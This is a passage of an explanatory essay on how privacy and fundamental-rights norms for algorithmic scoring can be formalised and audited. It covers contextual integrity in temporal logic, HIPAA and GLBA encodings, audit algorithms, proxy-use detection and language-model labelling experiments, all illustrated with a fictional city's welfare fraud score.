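A council could also state its preferences in advance. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) represents such preferences as a chain of rights for a particular scenario. The chain "privacy ⊗ public health" puts privacy first, but lets public health take its place if the scenario demotes privacy. In one example, a provider trains an AI system on clinical data without consent during a lethal pandemic. This demotes privacy and promotes public health, so the rules select public health.

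The conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. For example, the reason for setting privacy aside no longer applies once the pandemic ends. Defeasible conclusions suit scoring systems because the systems' performance changes over time. The city could adopt the rule that its score may limit privacy as long as at least 10% of investigations find fraud. The present rate of 13% meets that rule, but the city would have to stop using the score if the rate fell to 9%. An auditor can verify the rate and confirm that the city stopped when required.

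Ferrigno and colleagues leave the question of whether the loss of privacy was acceptable to an earlier proportionality analysis, which produces the ranking for each scenario. An auditor can therefore use the rules to check that a decision follows from the ranking, but must look elsewhere for the ranking's justification.

The paper uses numbers again to add up the effects across scenarios. In a chain of y rights, the right in position x counts for y/x, so the first of two rights counts 2 and the second counts 1. The total adds the values of the selected rights and subtracts those of the demoted ones. The pandemic example therefore scores 1 − 2 = −1, although the rules had chosen public health. A developer who used this total to minimise risk would prefer to avoid the use that the rules had accepted. The total also treats first place as worth exactly twice second place, which again derives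 a ratio from a ranking alone. The paper presents the framework as conceptual groundwork and leaves a complete formal model to future work.

### Risk scenarios and matrices

Other scholars begin with the ways a system could cause harm. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, adapt a model from climate research that breaks risk into four determinants. For the city, they might look like this:

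- Hazard: the model learned from biased investigations.
- Exposure: 10,000 people depend on the benefits.
- Vulnerability: many recipients have no savings and could not survive a wrongful suspension.
- Response: caseworkers review each flag, and recipients can appeal.

The same model could pose a small risk in a city that sends polite letters and a serious one in a city that stops payments immediately. An auditor can check whether the scenario matches practice, for example by comparing the promised review with the caseworkers' logs.

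Novelli and colleagues then apply a simplified weight formula, without the reliability terms, to the AI Act's risk categories rather than to the AI system itself. The numerator is how far the legal restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, such as public safety, and the denominator is the importance of a value at risk, such as privacy. They suggest changing the category if the result is below 1 or above 4.

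Novelli and colleagues use a scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16, but their worked example, (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, includes an 8, which is not on the scale. The result is just within the accepted range. Replacing the 8 with the next lower grade, 4, gives 8, which fails, while replacing it with the next higher grade, 16, gives 2, which passes. An auditor who recalculated the example with permitted values would have to choose whether it passes. Leaving out reliability also means that a speculative harm counts as much as a documented one. Novelli and colleagues say the numbers are only there for clarity, and they also allow comparisons without them.

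Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls the design of assessment models the "elephant in the room" of the Act. He draws on risk management and earlier human rights assessments to develop the building blocks of a template. The template rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on ordinal scales from low to very high. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the share of people exposed to it, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. A lookup table, or matrix, converts each pair of likelihood and severity ratings into a single rating.

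This avoids multiplying grades, but the person who fills in the table makes a similar choice. If they grade both "low likelihood, very high severity" and "high likelihood, low severity" as "medium", they have decided that a rare eviction and a frequent nuisance deserve the same concern. The boundaries between grades also matter. An official could call an honest recipient's 8% chance of investigation in the city low, even though it means 784 honest recipients are investigated.

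An auditor can check that the city defined the grades in advance, used the right cells of the matrix and lowered a rating only after a safeguard had proved effective. Two assessors can also rate the same system separately. If one rates it "medium" and the other "very high", the definitions are too vague to support a pass mark. Even a reliable matrix can only help grade the interference with a right, and the city still has to compare that harm with what the score achieves.

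### Can fairness be automated?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell raised a related doubt about automating tests for discrimination. EU equality law forbids apparently neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a difference matters and what can justify it, so developers cannot translate the law into one fixed test that a program applies everywhere.

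They still see a large role for statistics. They propose that organisations routinely report conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after taking a relevant factor into account. Suppose the city flags 12% of single parents and 7% of other recipients. It flags 15% of people who claim childcare support and 5% of people who claim only housing support, and within each benefit single parents are flagged no more often than others. The overall gap appears because 70% of single parents claim childcare support, compared with 20% of other recipients.

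Software can calculate all these figures, but it cannot determine which comparison the law requires. If fraud is more common in childcare claims, the type of benefit may explain the gap. But if the city checks those claims more often because of an old prejudice about single parents, adjusting for benefit type would hide the discrimination.

A legislature could remove some of this uncertainty by fixing a threshold. US employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" guideline, under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate usually counts as evidence of adverse impact. An auditor can apply such a rule to any list of results. But a fixed ratio leaves out the context that EU judges consider. The same ratio applies to a small workplace and a national benefits agency, and an organisation can adjust its results to land just above the line. A threshold therefore works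 better as a trigger for closer review by a court or regulator than as proof that a score is fair.

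## Can contextual norms be written in logic and checked?

An informational norm is easier to formalise than the balancing step because a data flow either meets the norm's conditions or does not, so no grading is needed. Software can therefore compare a written norm with a record of who sent what to whom. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, showed how to write such norms in temporal logic, which expresses statements about the order of events. Later researchers extended the logic to express the disclosure rules of two US privacy laws, and built tools that check logs, program code and requests for documents.

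### How the 2006 logic works

The model has five parts:

1. Agents hold roles, such as patient, doctor or insurer.
2. Agents send messages. Each message contains attributes of a subject, such as Alice's diagnosis, and the subject may be neither the sender nor the recipient.
3. Agents know what they have received and can infer some further attributes from it.
4. The events form a history, called a trace, which keeps them in order.
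5. A norm is a formula, and every trace either satisfies it or breaks it.

Norms are either positive or negative. A positive norm permits a flow *if* a condition holds, and a negative norm permits a flow *only if* a condition holds. HIPAA, the US law on health data, has both. One of its positive norms lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. One of its negative norms requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions.

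A flow complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

(P1 ∨ P2 ∨ …) ∧ (N1 ∧ N2 ∧ …)

Here P stands for a positive norm, N for a negative one, ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". A negative norm therefore overrides any permission. The first HIPAA clause permits a doctor to send psychotherapy notes to a colleague for treatment, but the second still requires the patient's authorisation.

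Temporal operators such as "at some time in the past", "since" and "at every time in the future" express many transmission principles. Consent must come before the information flows, and confidentiality means that the recipient never passes it on afterwards. Ordinary access control mostly depends on who wants to open a file, and takes little account of whom the file concerns or what the reader must do next.

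### A norm for the city

Suppose the fictional city's council adopts a norm for sending fraud scores to the housing office. The housing office may receive a person's score only if a caseworker has confirmed it and the model has not recalculated it since, and the city must tell the person within 14 days of the transfer. In symbols:

G ∀p, q: send(p, housing, score(q)) → (¬rescore(q) S confirm(q)) ∧ F≤14 tell(q)

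The formula means that at every time (G), for every sender p and every person q (∀), if p sends q's score to the housing office, then (→) the score has not (¬) been recalculated since (S) a caseworker confirmed it, and the city notifies q within the next 14 days (F≤14). The 14-day limit needs a later version of the logic, because the 2006 version orders events but does not measure the time between them.

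This is a negative norm, so a positive norm must also permit the transfer. Assume that a by-law does. An auditor checks the log on day 25 and finds four transfers:

| Person | Score confirmed | Score recalculated | Score sent | Person told | Result on day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Day 1 | No | Day 3 | Day 10 | Met |
| Ben | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 12 | Not met |
| Carla | Day 18 | No | Day 20 | Not yet | Undetermined |
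| David | Record missing | No | Day 7 | Day 11 | Undetermined |

Ben's transfer fails because no caseworker had confirmed the new figure the housing office received. Telling him on day 12 doesn't fix that. The city has until day 34 to tell Carla. David's district has lost its file of confirmations, so nobody can yet say whether a caseworker confirmed his score. If the file existed and was complete, a blank entry would mean the city had broken the norm. The auditor therefore has to find out whether a blank means that no caseworker confirmed the score or that nobody recorded the confirmation.

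### Weak and strong compliance

An official who is about to send Carla's score on day 20 cannot wait until day 34 to learn whether the transfer complies. The 2006 work offers two definitions for this situation, which Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, summarise:

- Weak compliance: the action satisfies everything that the policy requires at present, and any future duties remain open.
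- Strong compliance: at least one possible future contains the action and satisfies the whole policy.

Weak and strong compliance differ when a transfer creates a duty that nobody can fulfil. Suppose another city rule forbids staff from telling people that they have a fraud score. Sending Carla's score is still weakly compliant, because a caseworker has confirmed it. But sending it also obliges the city to tell her she has a score, which the new rule forbids. No possible future satisfies both rules, so the transfer is not strongly compliant.

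Checking weak compliance takes less computation because it depends only on events so far. A later algorithm that generalises this check takes time polynomial in the size of the log, so making the log ten times as long multiplies the running time by a limited factor. To check strong compliance, software must determine whether a suitable future exists. For the basic form of temporal logic, that problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the policy, which is tolerable for a dozen norms. The city could run the strong check once, when it drafts its rules, to find contradictory duties. It could run the weak check on every transfer, though neither check predicts whether staff will write to Carla.

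According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues could state norms about "every person", but their early tools could automatically enforce only formulas without such phrases. With those tools, the city would have needed a separate copy of its norm for each of its 10,000 benefit recipients. Later logics removed this restriction, and others made monitoring faster by keeping a compact summary of past events instead of the whole history.

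### Encoding two whole laws

The first encodings covered only a handful of clauses. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) encodes all the parts of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a financial data law, that concern the transmission of information. The encoding fills about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. It omits sections with abstract demands, such as a duty to set standards for the security of customer records.

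| | HIPAA | GLBA |
|---|---|---|
| Positive norms | 58 | 0 |
| Negative norms | 7 | 5 |
| Exceptions | 19 | 10 |
| All clauses | 84 | 15 |
| Clauses that need no audit effort per disclosure | 17 | 8 |
| Clauses that need no effort, or a little from a non-expert | 47 | 12 |

When no clause covers a new kind of disclosure, HIPAA forbids it and GLBA permits it. A city that writes its own norms must choose one of these defaults, and that choice may matter more than any single norm.

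The translation also exposed a loophole. Under GLBA, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there itself. But the clause covers only companies that receive data directly from a bank. If the bank sends data to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B, B can send it to anyone. The researchers proposed a version that follows data from its origin, however many companies have handled it. The city's norm has a similar gap, because it controls who may send scores to the housing office but not what the office does with them.

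Other problems were ambiguities. HIPAA lets a hospital give data to a health authority to control a disease, but does not make clear whether the authority may later use the data for something else. Anyone writing the rule as a formula has to settle such points, though a lawyer might have noticed these gaps without logic.

The researchers estimated the audit effort by reading the clauses and did not measure it in a hospital. Their estimates assume some sensible preparation. For example, if a bank's lawyers approve one standard privacy notice, an auditor need not read each copy. If a hospital's information desk can open only the patient directory, its staff cannot disclose anything else from the records. Even so, 37 of HIPAA's 84 clauses would need substantial work by a medical or legal expert for each disclosure. One of these clauses depends on whether a hospital suspects that a patient died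 because of a crime.

### Auditing over incomplete logs

Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Datta designed an algorithm called *reduce* for logs that do not contain every fact. As Datta and colleagues explain, it treats each basic statement as true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown because it concerns someone's purpose or belief, because it lies in the future or because the auditor lacks the relevant database. The audit then proceeds in rounds:

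1. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows.
2. It returns a shorter policy that contains only the open conditions.
3. When new records arrive, or a human auditor settles an open condition, it checks the shorter policy again.

The process ends when the result is "no violation" or "violation". In the city, *reduce* would return "tell Carla by day 34" for Carla's transfer and the condition about a caseworker's confirmation for David's. These outcomes match the three results of an auditable constraint, and the auditor can see from the shorter policy which evidence to look for. The researchers proved that new information never reverses a settled result. That guarantee assumes the log only grows. If someone corrects the date of Ana's confirmation from day 1 to day 4, the auditor has to start again.

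Norms about every possible message are hard to check because there are infinitely many possible messages. The algorithm therefore requires each "for every" to have a condition that limits it to a finite list, such as the messages the log shows were sent. Software can test in advance whether a policy has this form.

The researchers used *reduce* to check simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and found that it could handle logs of realistic size. Simulated logs are good evidence of speed, but they can't show whether hospitals record the facts the rule depends on. An earlier HIPAA checker for medical messages, by Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram, avoided open conditions by accepting whatever purpose the message stated. This makes auditing easier, but someone could evade the check by falsely entering "treatment" as the purpose. *Reduce* leaves the purpose unknown until someone supplies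 evidence.

Human auditors will rarely have time to settle every open condition, so Datta's group also developed a method for dividing their time. After each audit round, it shifts effort towards the kinds of access where inspections have been useful, such as staff opening celebrities' files. It makes no assumption about how often staff break the rules, and it allows for staff who know the method and adapt to it. Its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed division of effort, chosen with hindsight, by at most about 2√(2 ln N / T), where N is the number of possible choices and T the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds halve this limit, so it shrinks faster for organisations that audit weekly than for those that audit once a year.

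### Purposes as plans

Purpose is the hardest of the common conditions to check, because a log records what people did and not why. Michael Tschantz, Datta and Jeannette Wing defined an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible, without redundant steps. Their algorithm compares the log with such plans, using a model of the choices the person faced.

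Suppose a housing officer may open benefit files only to decide on rent subsidies. Without any file, she decides 70% of applications correctly. Opening the applicant's income record raises this to 95%, and also opening the record of missed appointments doesn't raise it further. The best plan for the permitted purpose therefore uses only the income record. If the log shows that she opened both, opening the record of missed appointments is evidence of some other purpose.

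The method works better for accusing than for clearing someone. An officer who is handling a neighbour's application and opens the neighbour's income record out of curiosity leaves the same log as an honest colleague would. An accusation can also be wrong if the auditor's model is incomplete. If the officer had reason to think that missed appointments were relevant, and the model leaves that out, the algorithm will flag a proper search.

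Tschantz later led a project, with Nissenbaum, to model whole contexts in a similar way, since most contexts serve some goal, such as health. The project's description, SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, says that uptake of the theory among computer scientists "has been limited". A later summary, SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6*, lists difficulties that include possible competition between contexts and frequent disagreement between people. The housing office would be a hard case because it serves both people who urgently need a home and neighbours who want quiet tenants, and the best plan depends on which goal matters more.

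### Legalease and Grok

Microsoft applied policy checking to working code rather than to logs. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014), by Shayak Sen, Saikat Guha and colleagues, including Datta and Wing, describes the system. Privacy staff write prohibitions with exceptions in a simple language called Legalease, for instance that no program may use IP addresses for advertising unless it has shortened them first. An inventory called Grok traces how data move between programs and labels the data by type. Software then compares the labelled flows with the rules.

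A small team set up the system, which checked millions of lines of code for the search engine Bing every day. This is much stronger evidence of practical use than a test on simulated logs. However, its rules are simpler: they restrict which types of data a program may use and for what, and cannot easily express the city's duty to tell someone within 14 days. The result also depends on the labels. If Grok mislabeled a column of fraud scores as ordinary account numbers, a rule about fraud scores would not catch misuse of that column.

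### Datalog rules and the flows they allow together

In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) wrote norms for education in Datalog, a small logical language in which every query is certain to finish. They drew the norms from a survey with 1,400 questions and more than 450 respondents. Flows that enough respondents approved became rules, each stating the context and the five parameters of a permitted flow.

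Once the rules are written, a theorem prover can test them before anyone sends any data. One test checked that a professor may not send a student's grade to another student unless the recipient is a teaching assistant. If the rules fail such a test, the prover produces an example of a flow that they allow but should not.

The city could test whether its rules let a fraud score reach a private landlord. One rule might let the benefits office inform the housing office, a second might let the housing office inform a housing association, and a third might let the association share "tenancy risks" with landlords. Each rule could look harmless to the department that wrote it. The prover would find that the three together let the score reach a landlord, much as translating GLBA showed what happens after two transfers.

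*The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) applied the approach to software that prevents data leaks. According to the paper, a correct implementation allows exactly the flows that follow the stated norms. This can hold only for flows that pass through the software. *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies* (2022) used a related kind of logic programming to simulate what could happen under HIPAA and to identify which clauses a sequence of events violates. A council could use such a simulation to compare two drafts of a norm before voting.

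### Keeping the language model out of the decision

Writing norms by hand takes a lot of expert work. *Privacy Checklist* (2024) criticises the logical approaches for this and says they fail to scale because legal documents are so complex. The criticism is partly fair, since each new law needs its own translation, but hospitals across the United States could share one good encoding of HIPAA. A clinic's or a city's own rules are more of a problem, because nobody else will encode them.

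*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a shortcut using language models works in a system where an AI assistant retrieves documents for staff. The assistant receives only documents released by a separate program, the gate. The gate reads a label on each document that states how sensitive the content is and which roles may see it. For documents about a particular person, the requester must also have an assigned relationship with that person, so a doctor cannot open the charts of every patient in the clinic. Rewording a request cannot change the gate's decision.

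The test used a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 combinations of person and document. With labels written by hand, the gate permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that the program works as designed, which is all that such a test can confirm. The researchers then had six language models write the labels, one of them in two settings:

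- The models matched the human label for sensitivity on 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the list of permitted roles on only 23% to 80%.
- With the models' labels, the gate released 9 to 64 document-person combinations that the policy forbade, and refused 26 to 100 that it allowed.
- When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed.

The researchers conclude that an accountable person or body should decide who may receive a document, while a model may draft descriptions of its content. Their main reason, a convincing one, is that a document's text often does not determine who ought to read it. For example, a medical bill does not show whether the clinic lets nurses see bills. A more capable model could not learn this from the bill either, though it could apply a written policy that covered the point.

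The error rates are weaker evidence than the instability between runs. One annotator wrote the reference labels, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The models also got general guidance on roles rather than the complete policy, and newer models may do better. The instability does not depend on the annotator, and it is a good reason to review a model's first draft before it becomes policy.

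Another test used 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA. The most accurate model matched the courts' decisions on 87.8% of them but would have permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Overall accuracy overstates how well the model detects prohibited disclosures because they are rare enough that a model could miss all 20 and still score 91%.

Privacy Conductor's norms are simpler than the 2006 norms. The gate does not use earlier requests and has no separate check for the transmission principle. To enforce the city's norm, the benefits office would have to maintain a label showing whether a caseworker has confirmed the current score, and remove it after every recalculation. The duty to tell the person applies after the gate's decision, so the city would still need to audit its log later.

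### Vague words, missing facts and bad norms

In most of these systems, a vague term becomes a placeholder that a person must fill in. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) describes a partial remedy, a family of logics that organises data types and purposes into hierarchies, so that software can work out that a ban on sharing financial data also covers income. The software cannot settle what a caseworker must do to "confirm" a score. The council could define confirmation as a dated entry with at least one reason from the person's file. An auditor can check for that entry, but a hurried caseworker could paste the same reason into every file.

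Software can check a norm only against recorded facts. If a benefits officer reads Ben's score to a colleague over the phone, the log contains no transfer and the software finds no violation. Many of the systems also rely on the sender to describe what a message contains, so they may not apply the norm to a score sent as "general correspondence". An auditor can catch some of these cases by looking in the housing office's tenant files for scores that have no matching transfer in the benefits office's log.

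These checks also do not establish that a norm deserves to be followed. DeYoung and colleagues use "norm" for the formula that represents a clause, and point out that the clause may not capture an appropriate social norm. Thornton and colleagues treat the quality of a policy as "a separate question". The formulas have no counterpart to the later stage of Nissenbaum's theory, which judges the norms themselves. PrivaCI's *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides on this research, says that the 2006 logic formalised the theory's "descriptive component". If the council deleted the requirement for a caseworker's confirmation, Ben's transfer would pass the check, even though the housing office would have received the same unconfirmed score.

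## Do the norms still apply when a score infers new facts?

Software that checks each data transfer can miss what the data reveal together. Suppose the fictional city's benefits office lawfully receives household water readings and keeps its own record of missed appointments. Low water use and several missed appointments may mean that a recipient is in hospital. The office obtained both inputs within the norms, but it can now make a good guess about the recipient's health without being told by the recipient or a doctor.

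Contextual integrity is hard to apply to an inferred diagnosis because an informational norm specifies a sender, and nobody sent the diagnosis. The 2006 logic allows for agents who infer further attributes, but its norms restrict only messages.

### The data food chain

Nissenbaum pictures data as a food chain, in which analysts turn lower-order data into higher-order data. The retailer Target, for example, used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. Higher-order data may put people in a familiar category, such as those with heart disease, or an invented one, such as "rural everlasting", a data broker's label for older, less educated country people of low net worth. Nissenbaum sees little difference between the two for privacy, because both sort people into classes for different treatment.

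Nissenbaum argues that the soundness of an inference has no bearing on whether the resulting flow of information is appropriate. Being allowed to buy fertiliser and diesel fuel, for example, does not make it acceptable to build a bomb from them. Similarly, if Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook may not infer it from the user's friends. Nissenbaum therefore rejects two common views as general rules. Companies often assume that they may infer whatever they like from data they obtained properly, which would extend the loose norms for shopping data to pregnancy. Many people feel the reverse, that the strict norms for pregnancy should also cover the vitamin purchases that reveal it.

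This approach also works when an inferred fact has no sender. The city's benefits office is still a recipient of health information, so the auditor can ask whether the office could properly have received the same fact directly. Germany applies a similar test, hypothetical re-collection, to reused police data.

The answer works only for facts that mean something to people. Nissenbaum admits that the theory is "at a loss" over what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and raw sensor signals. One maker of lighting and heating controls for large buildings insisted that privacy was irrelevant to its product because it recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those signals can show where people are, but there is no social norm about motion signals for a designer to consult. Nissenbaum proposes that organisations open such inferences to inspection and bear the burden of proving them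 harmless. The city could publish a list of the facts its score is known to reveal, though the list would omit any not yet discovered.

### Privacy nihilism

Some scholars suspect that AI can infer everything from everything, which would make rules about sensitive data pointless. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call abandoning data categories for this reason "privacy nihilism", and reply that many of the famous inferences are poor. In one well-cited study, researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to predict the results from the colours in the workers' social media photos. Clinicians diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations as well as questionnaires, so the model was predicting something narrower than depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complex concept onto data that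 barely represent it.

Errors can also build up when one inference feeds another. Some developers use a phone's motion sensor to infer how a person is moving, then infer the person's emotions from the movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both steps would be right only 64% of the time.

These are good reasons to distrust a supplier's claims, but they protect people less than they seem to. Someone labelled depressed can lose a job as easily because of a bad model as a good one. A prediction can also be accurate when nobody can explain why, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that such inferences remain a serious problem for rules based on data types alone. They argue more convincingly that the other four parameters still work. HIPAA, for instance, restricts who may receive health information and what they may do with it. A limit on recipients can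 be enforced even if a record reveals more than anyone expected.

Critics doubt that contextual integrity can apply to inferences at all. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that it covers only semantically meaningful data and gives no grounds for condemning a harmful practice that has become normal. They would define privacy as protection against harms from the use of data. They asked 400 students about 14 possible harms of using AI to infer personal traits in order to predict dropouts or choose job candidates. The students expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, but were much less inclined to see such data as inherently private.

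The first criticism holds for data primitives but not for most scores. "This customer is pregnant" is a meaningful statement however the retailer arrived at it, and a norm can apply to it. The survey is evidence of what students fear, not of harm that occurred. A test based only on harm would also let the city infer recipients' illnesses as long as nobody suffered for it.

### When part of a model stands in for a protected fact

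Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look at use instead of flow. They accept that nobody can stop an organisation with rich data from being able to infer a protected fact. Instead, they require the system to "simulate ignorance" of that fact when it makes decisions. A model breaks this requirement through proxy use if some part of its calculation meets two conditions and a human judge finds the use inappropriate:

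- Association: the part's result is closely associated with the protected fact.
- Influence: changing the part's result often changes the model's output.

The association between a part X and a protected fact Z is:

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. To measure influence, software replaces the part's result for one randomly chosen person with its result for another and calculates how often the output changes.

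Suppose one rule in the city's model adds points for low water use combined with missed appointments. The rule picks out 500 of the 10,000 recipients, including 400 of the 500 who are seriously ill. The association between the rule and serious illness is about 0.42. Two randomly chosen recipients differ on whether the rule picks them out only 9.5% of the time, so the rule's influence cannot exceed 0.095, even if it alone decides whom the city investigates. An auditor who set the influence threshold at 0.1 would miss every yes-or-no rule that picks out a group this small. The threshold therefore has to depend on the group's size.

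The method needs access to the model's code because a proxy may not be detectable from the outputs. A retailer could send baby adverts to pregnant customers and also to other customers who never look at adverts. The adverts might show no overall association with pregnancy, even though one branch of the model still detects it. The researchers proved that no definition based only on the function a model computes can satisfy four natural requirements at once. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always give the same answers may get different verdicts.

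To detect proxy use, software goes through the parts of the model and lists those that exceed both thresholds. A person then decides whether each use is appropriate. In a model that predicted school grades, for example, little study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol, but the researchers considered this use appropriate because study time is clearly relevant to grades. If the reviewer rejects a proxy, the software replaces that part, or a nearby part of the program, with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least and repeats this until no rejected proxy remains.

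Deleting a variable is less reliable. The researchers trained a model to predict income from census data without marital status, and it relied on relationship status, which is nearly the same thing. When they removed that variable too, the retrained model contained a weaker proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. If the city drops water use because the score does not need it, the retrained model may still infer illness from other data.

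### Many weak signals

The 2017 tool can miss a proxy made of many parts that each have little influence. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved this problem for models that add up weighted variables. They allow a proxy to contain any share of any variable's contribution, such as all of one and 70% of another. They measure association as the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient.

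They tested the method on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The variable most closely associated with a community's racial composition had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85. An auditor who checked the variables one at a time would have missed the stronger proxy. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with racial composition (0.65) than the crime rates themselves were (0.48).

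A fast version of the method sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses a proxy above the thresholds. If it finds nothing, the auditor has proof that no such proxy exists, though only for that linear model, population and pair of thresholds.

The method also lets someone exempt one variable as justified. Yeom and colleagues approximated a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting and found only weak proxies for race. Much of what they found came from gang membership, which they considered a plausible cause of violence. But if police had recorded gang membership more readily for one race, exempting it would hide that bias.

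An auditor who searches more widely may have the opposite problem of finding slight proxy use everywhere. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that some algorithms use any feature with even a small association with the outcome. The auditor should therefore examine the largest cases first.

Large neural networks are harder to test. In 2017, Datta and colleagues wrote that expressing one in their program language would make it prohibitively large. Their method also assumes that the operator does not try to evade it. It requires data on the protected fact, so the city would have to find out or estimate who is ill before it could prove that its score ignores illness.

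### Sensitive facts deduced from ordinary data

Under EU law, the strict rules for sensitive data can also apply to ordinary data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. Lithuania published online the declarations of interest of people who ran publicly funded bodies, including their partners' names. A partner's name is ordinary data, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, 2022), the EU Court of Justice held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. Wiggin, a law firm, explains that the GDPR's stronger protection therefore covers data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, this includes facts that someone can reach only by "deduction or cross-referencing".

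It is unclear how far this extends to statistical inference. A partner's name often reveals the sensitive fact directly, whereas low water use only makes illness more likely. Counting any increase in probability would turn almost everything the city holds into health data, but requiring certainty would let the city freely use an inference that was right nine times in ten. Proxy use offers a reasonable standard between the two. If part of the score tracks illness closely and affects who is investigated, the city can hardly argue that the connection is too weak to count.

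The court also found that combining published data can make an interference more serious, because the combined data give a detailed picture of a person's private life. The Lithuanian ethics commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself. The court replied that a lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights. This weakens any defence of the city's score based on a shortage of caseworkers.

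### Harm spread over several lawful steps

Information can also combine across separate conversations and companies. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, define a "compositional privacy harm" by three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. The harm would not have occurred without every step.
3. Together, the steps carry information out of its original setting, against that setting's norms, with a real effect on the person.

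In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the old diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. When the survivor later fills in an insurance form, the chatbot drafts answers that mention regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. The insurer never saw the earlier conversation, and the survivor submitted the answers personally.

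The case is invented and comes with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. It is also doubtful that the case meets the first condition. KC and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's reuse of the conversation may breach purpose limitation, and that the law protecting survivors may forbid the insurer from using indirect signs of cancer. Even so, an audit of the insurer alone would probably miss the problem. The second condition is easier to test because an auditor can have the chatbot fill in the form with its memory on and then off, and compare the insurer's ratings.

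### Scores from free text

General-purpose language models can draw inferences from ordinary writing. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite 2024 research by Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz on using such models to infer social media users' psychological dispositions. If the city asked a model like this to rate fraud risk from applicants' letters, the auditor would have no fixed list of variables to inspect. A letter might mention an illness or only hint at it.

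The auditor could add a sentence about a hospital stay to 1,000 letters and compare the scores. A consistent change would show that the model responds to that sentence. If the scores didn't change, the model might still be inferring illness from other clues. Conceptual overfitting is also a risk if the city, like Amsterdam, uses caseworkers' suspicions as training labels.

### What can a constraint prove?

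The city could restrict which inputs go into the score, what the model does with them, or who receives the result. The thresholds in the table are only examples.

| Constraint | Example | What a pass proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On inputs | The score uses no health records | Health records did not enter the model, if the auditor checked the actual data feed | Whether other data reveal illness |
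| On what the model uses | No part has an association with serious illness of 0.1 or more and an influence of 0.01 or more | No such proxy exists among the parts the method covers, for the population tested | Proxies the method cannot express, and whether the thresholds are right |
| On recipients | Only the benefits office sees the score | Nobody else opened it through a logged channel | What the benefits office itself infers, and any unlogged sharing |

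A limit on inputs is the easiest of the three to check, but it shows the least about inference. The proxy test is much more informative for a simple model whose code the auditor can read. For a model that scores free text, a limit on recipients may be the only one the auditor can verify with confidence.

The city would need that limit even if its model passed the proxy test. The test is designed to allow a model to encode a fact without that fact affecting the decision. If the housing office received the model's intermediate results along with the score, it could still learn of an illness even if that illness had never changed anyone's score.

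## Who decides what the norms are?

An auditor can confirm that only the benefits office opens the fictional city's fraud scores, but someone must first decide that no other office should see them. The norms used in software that checks data flows have mostly come from laws and court rulings, professional practice or surveys, and some now come from language models.

### Laws and professional codes

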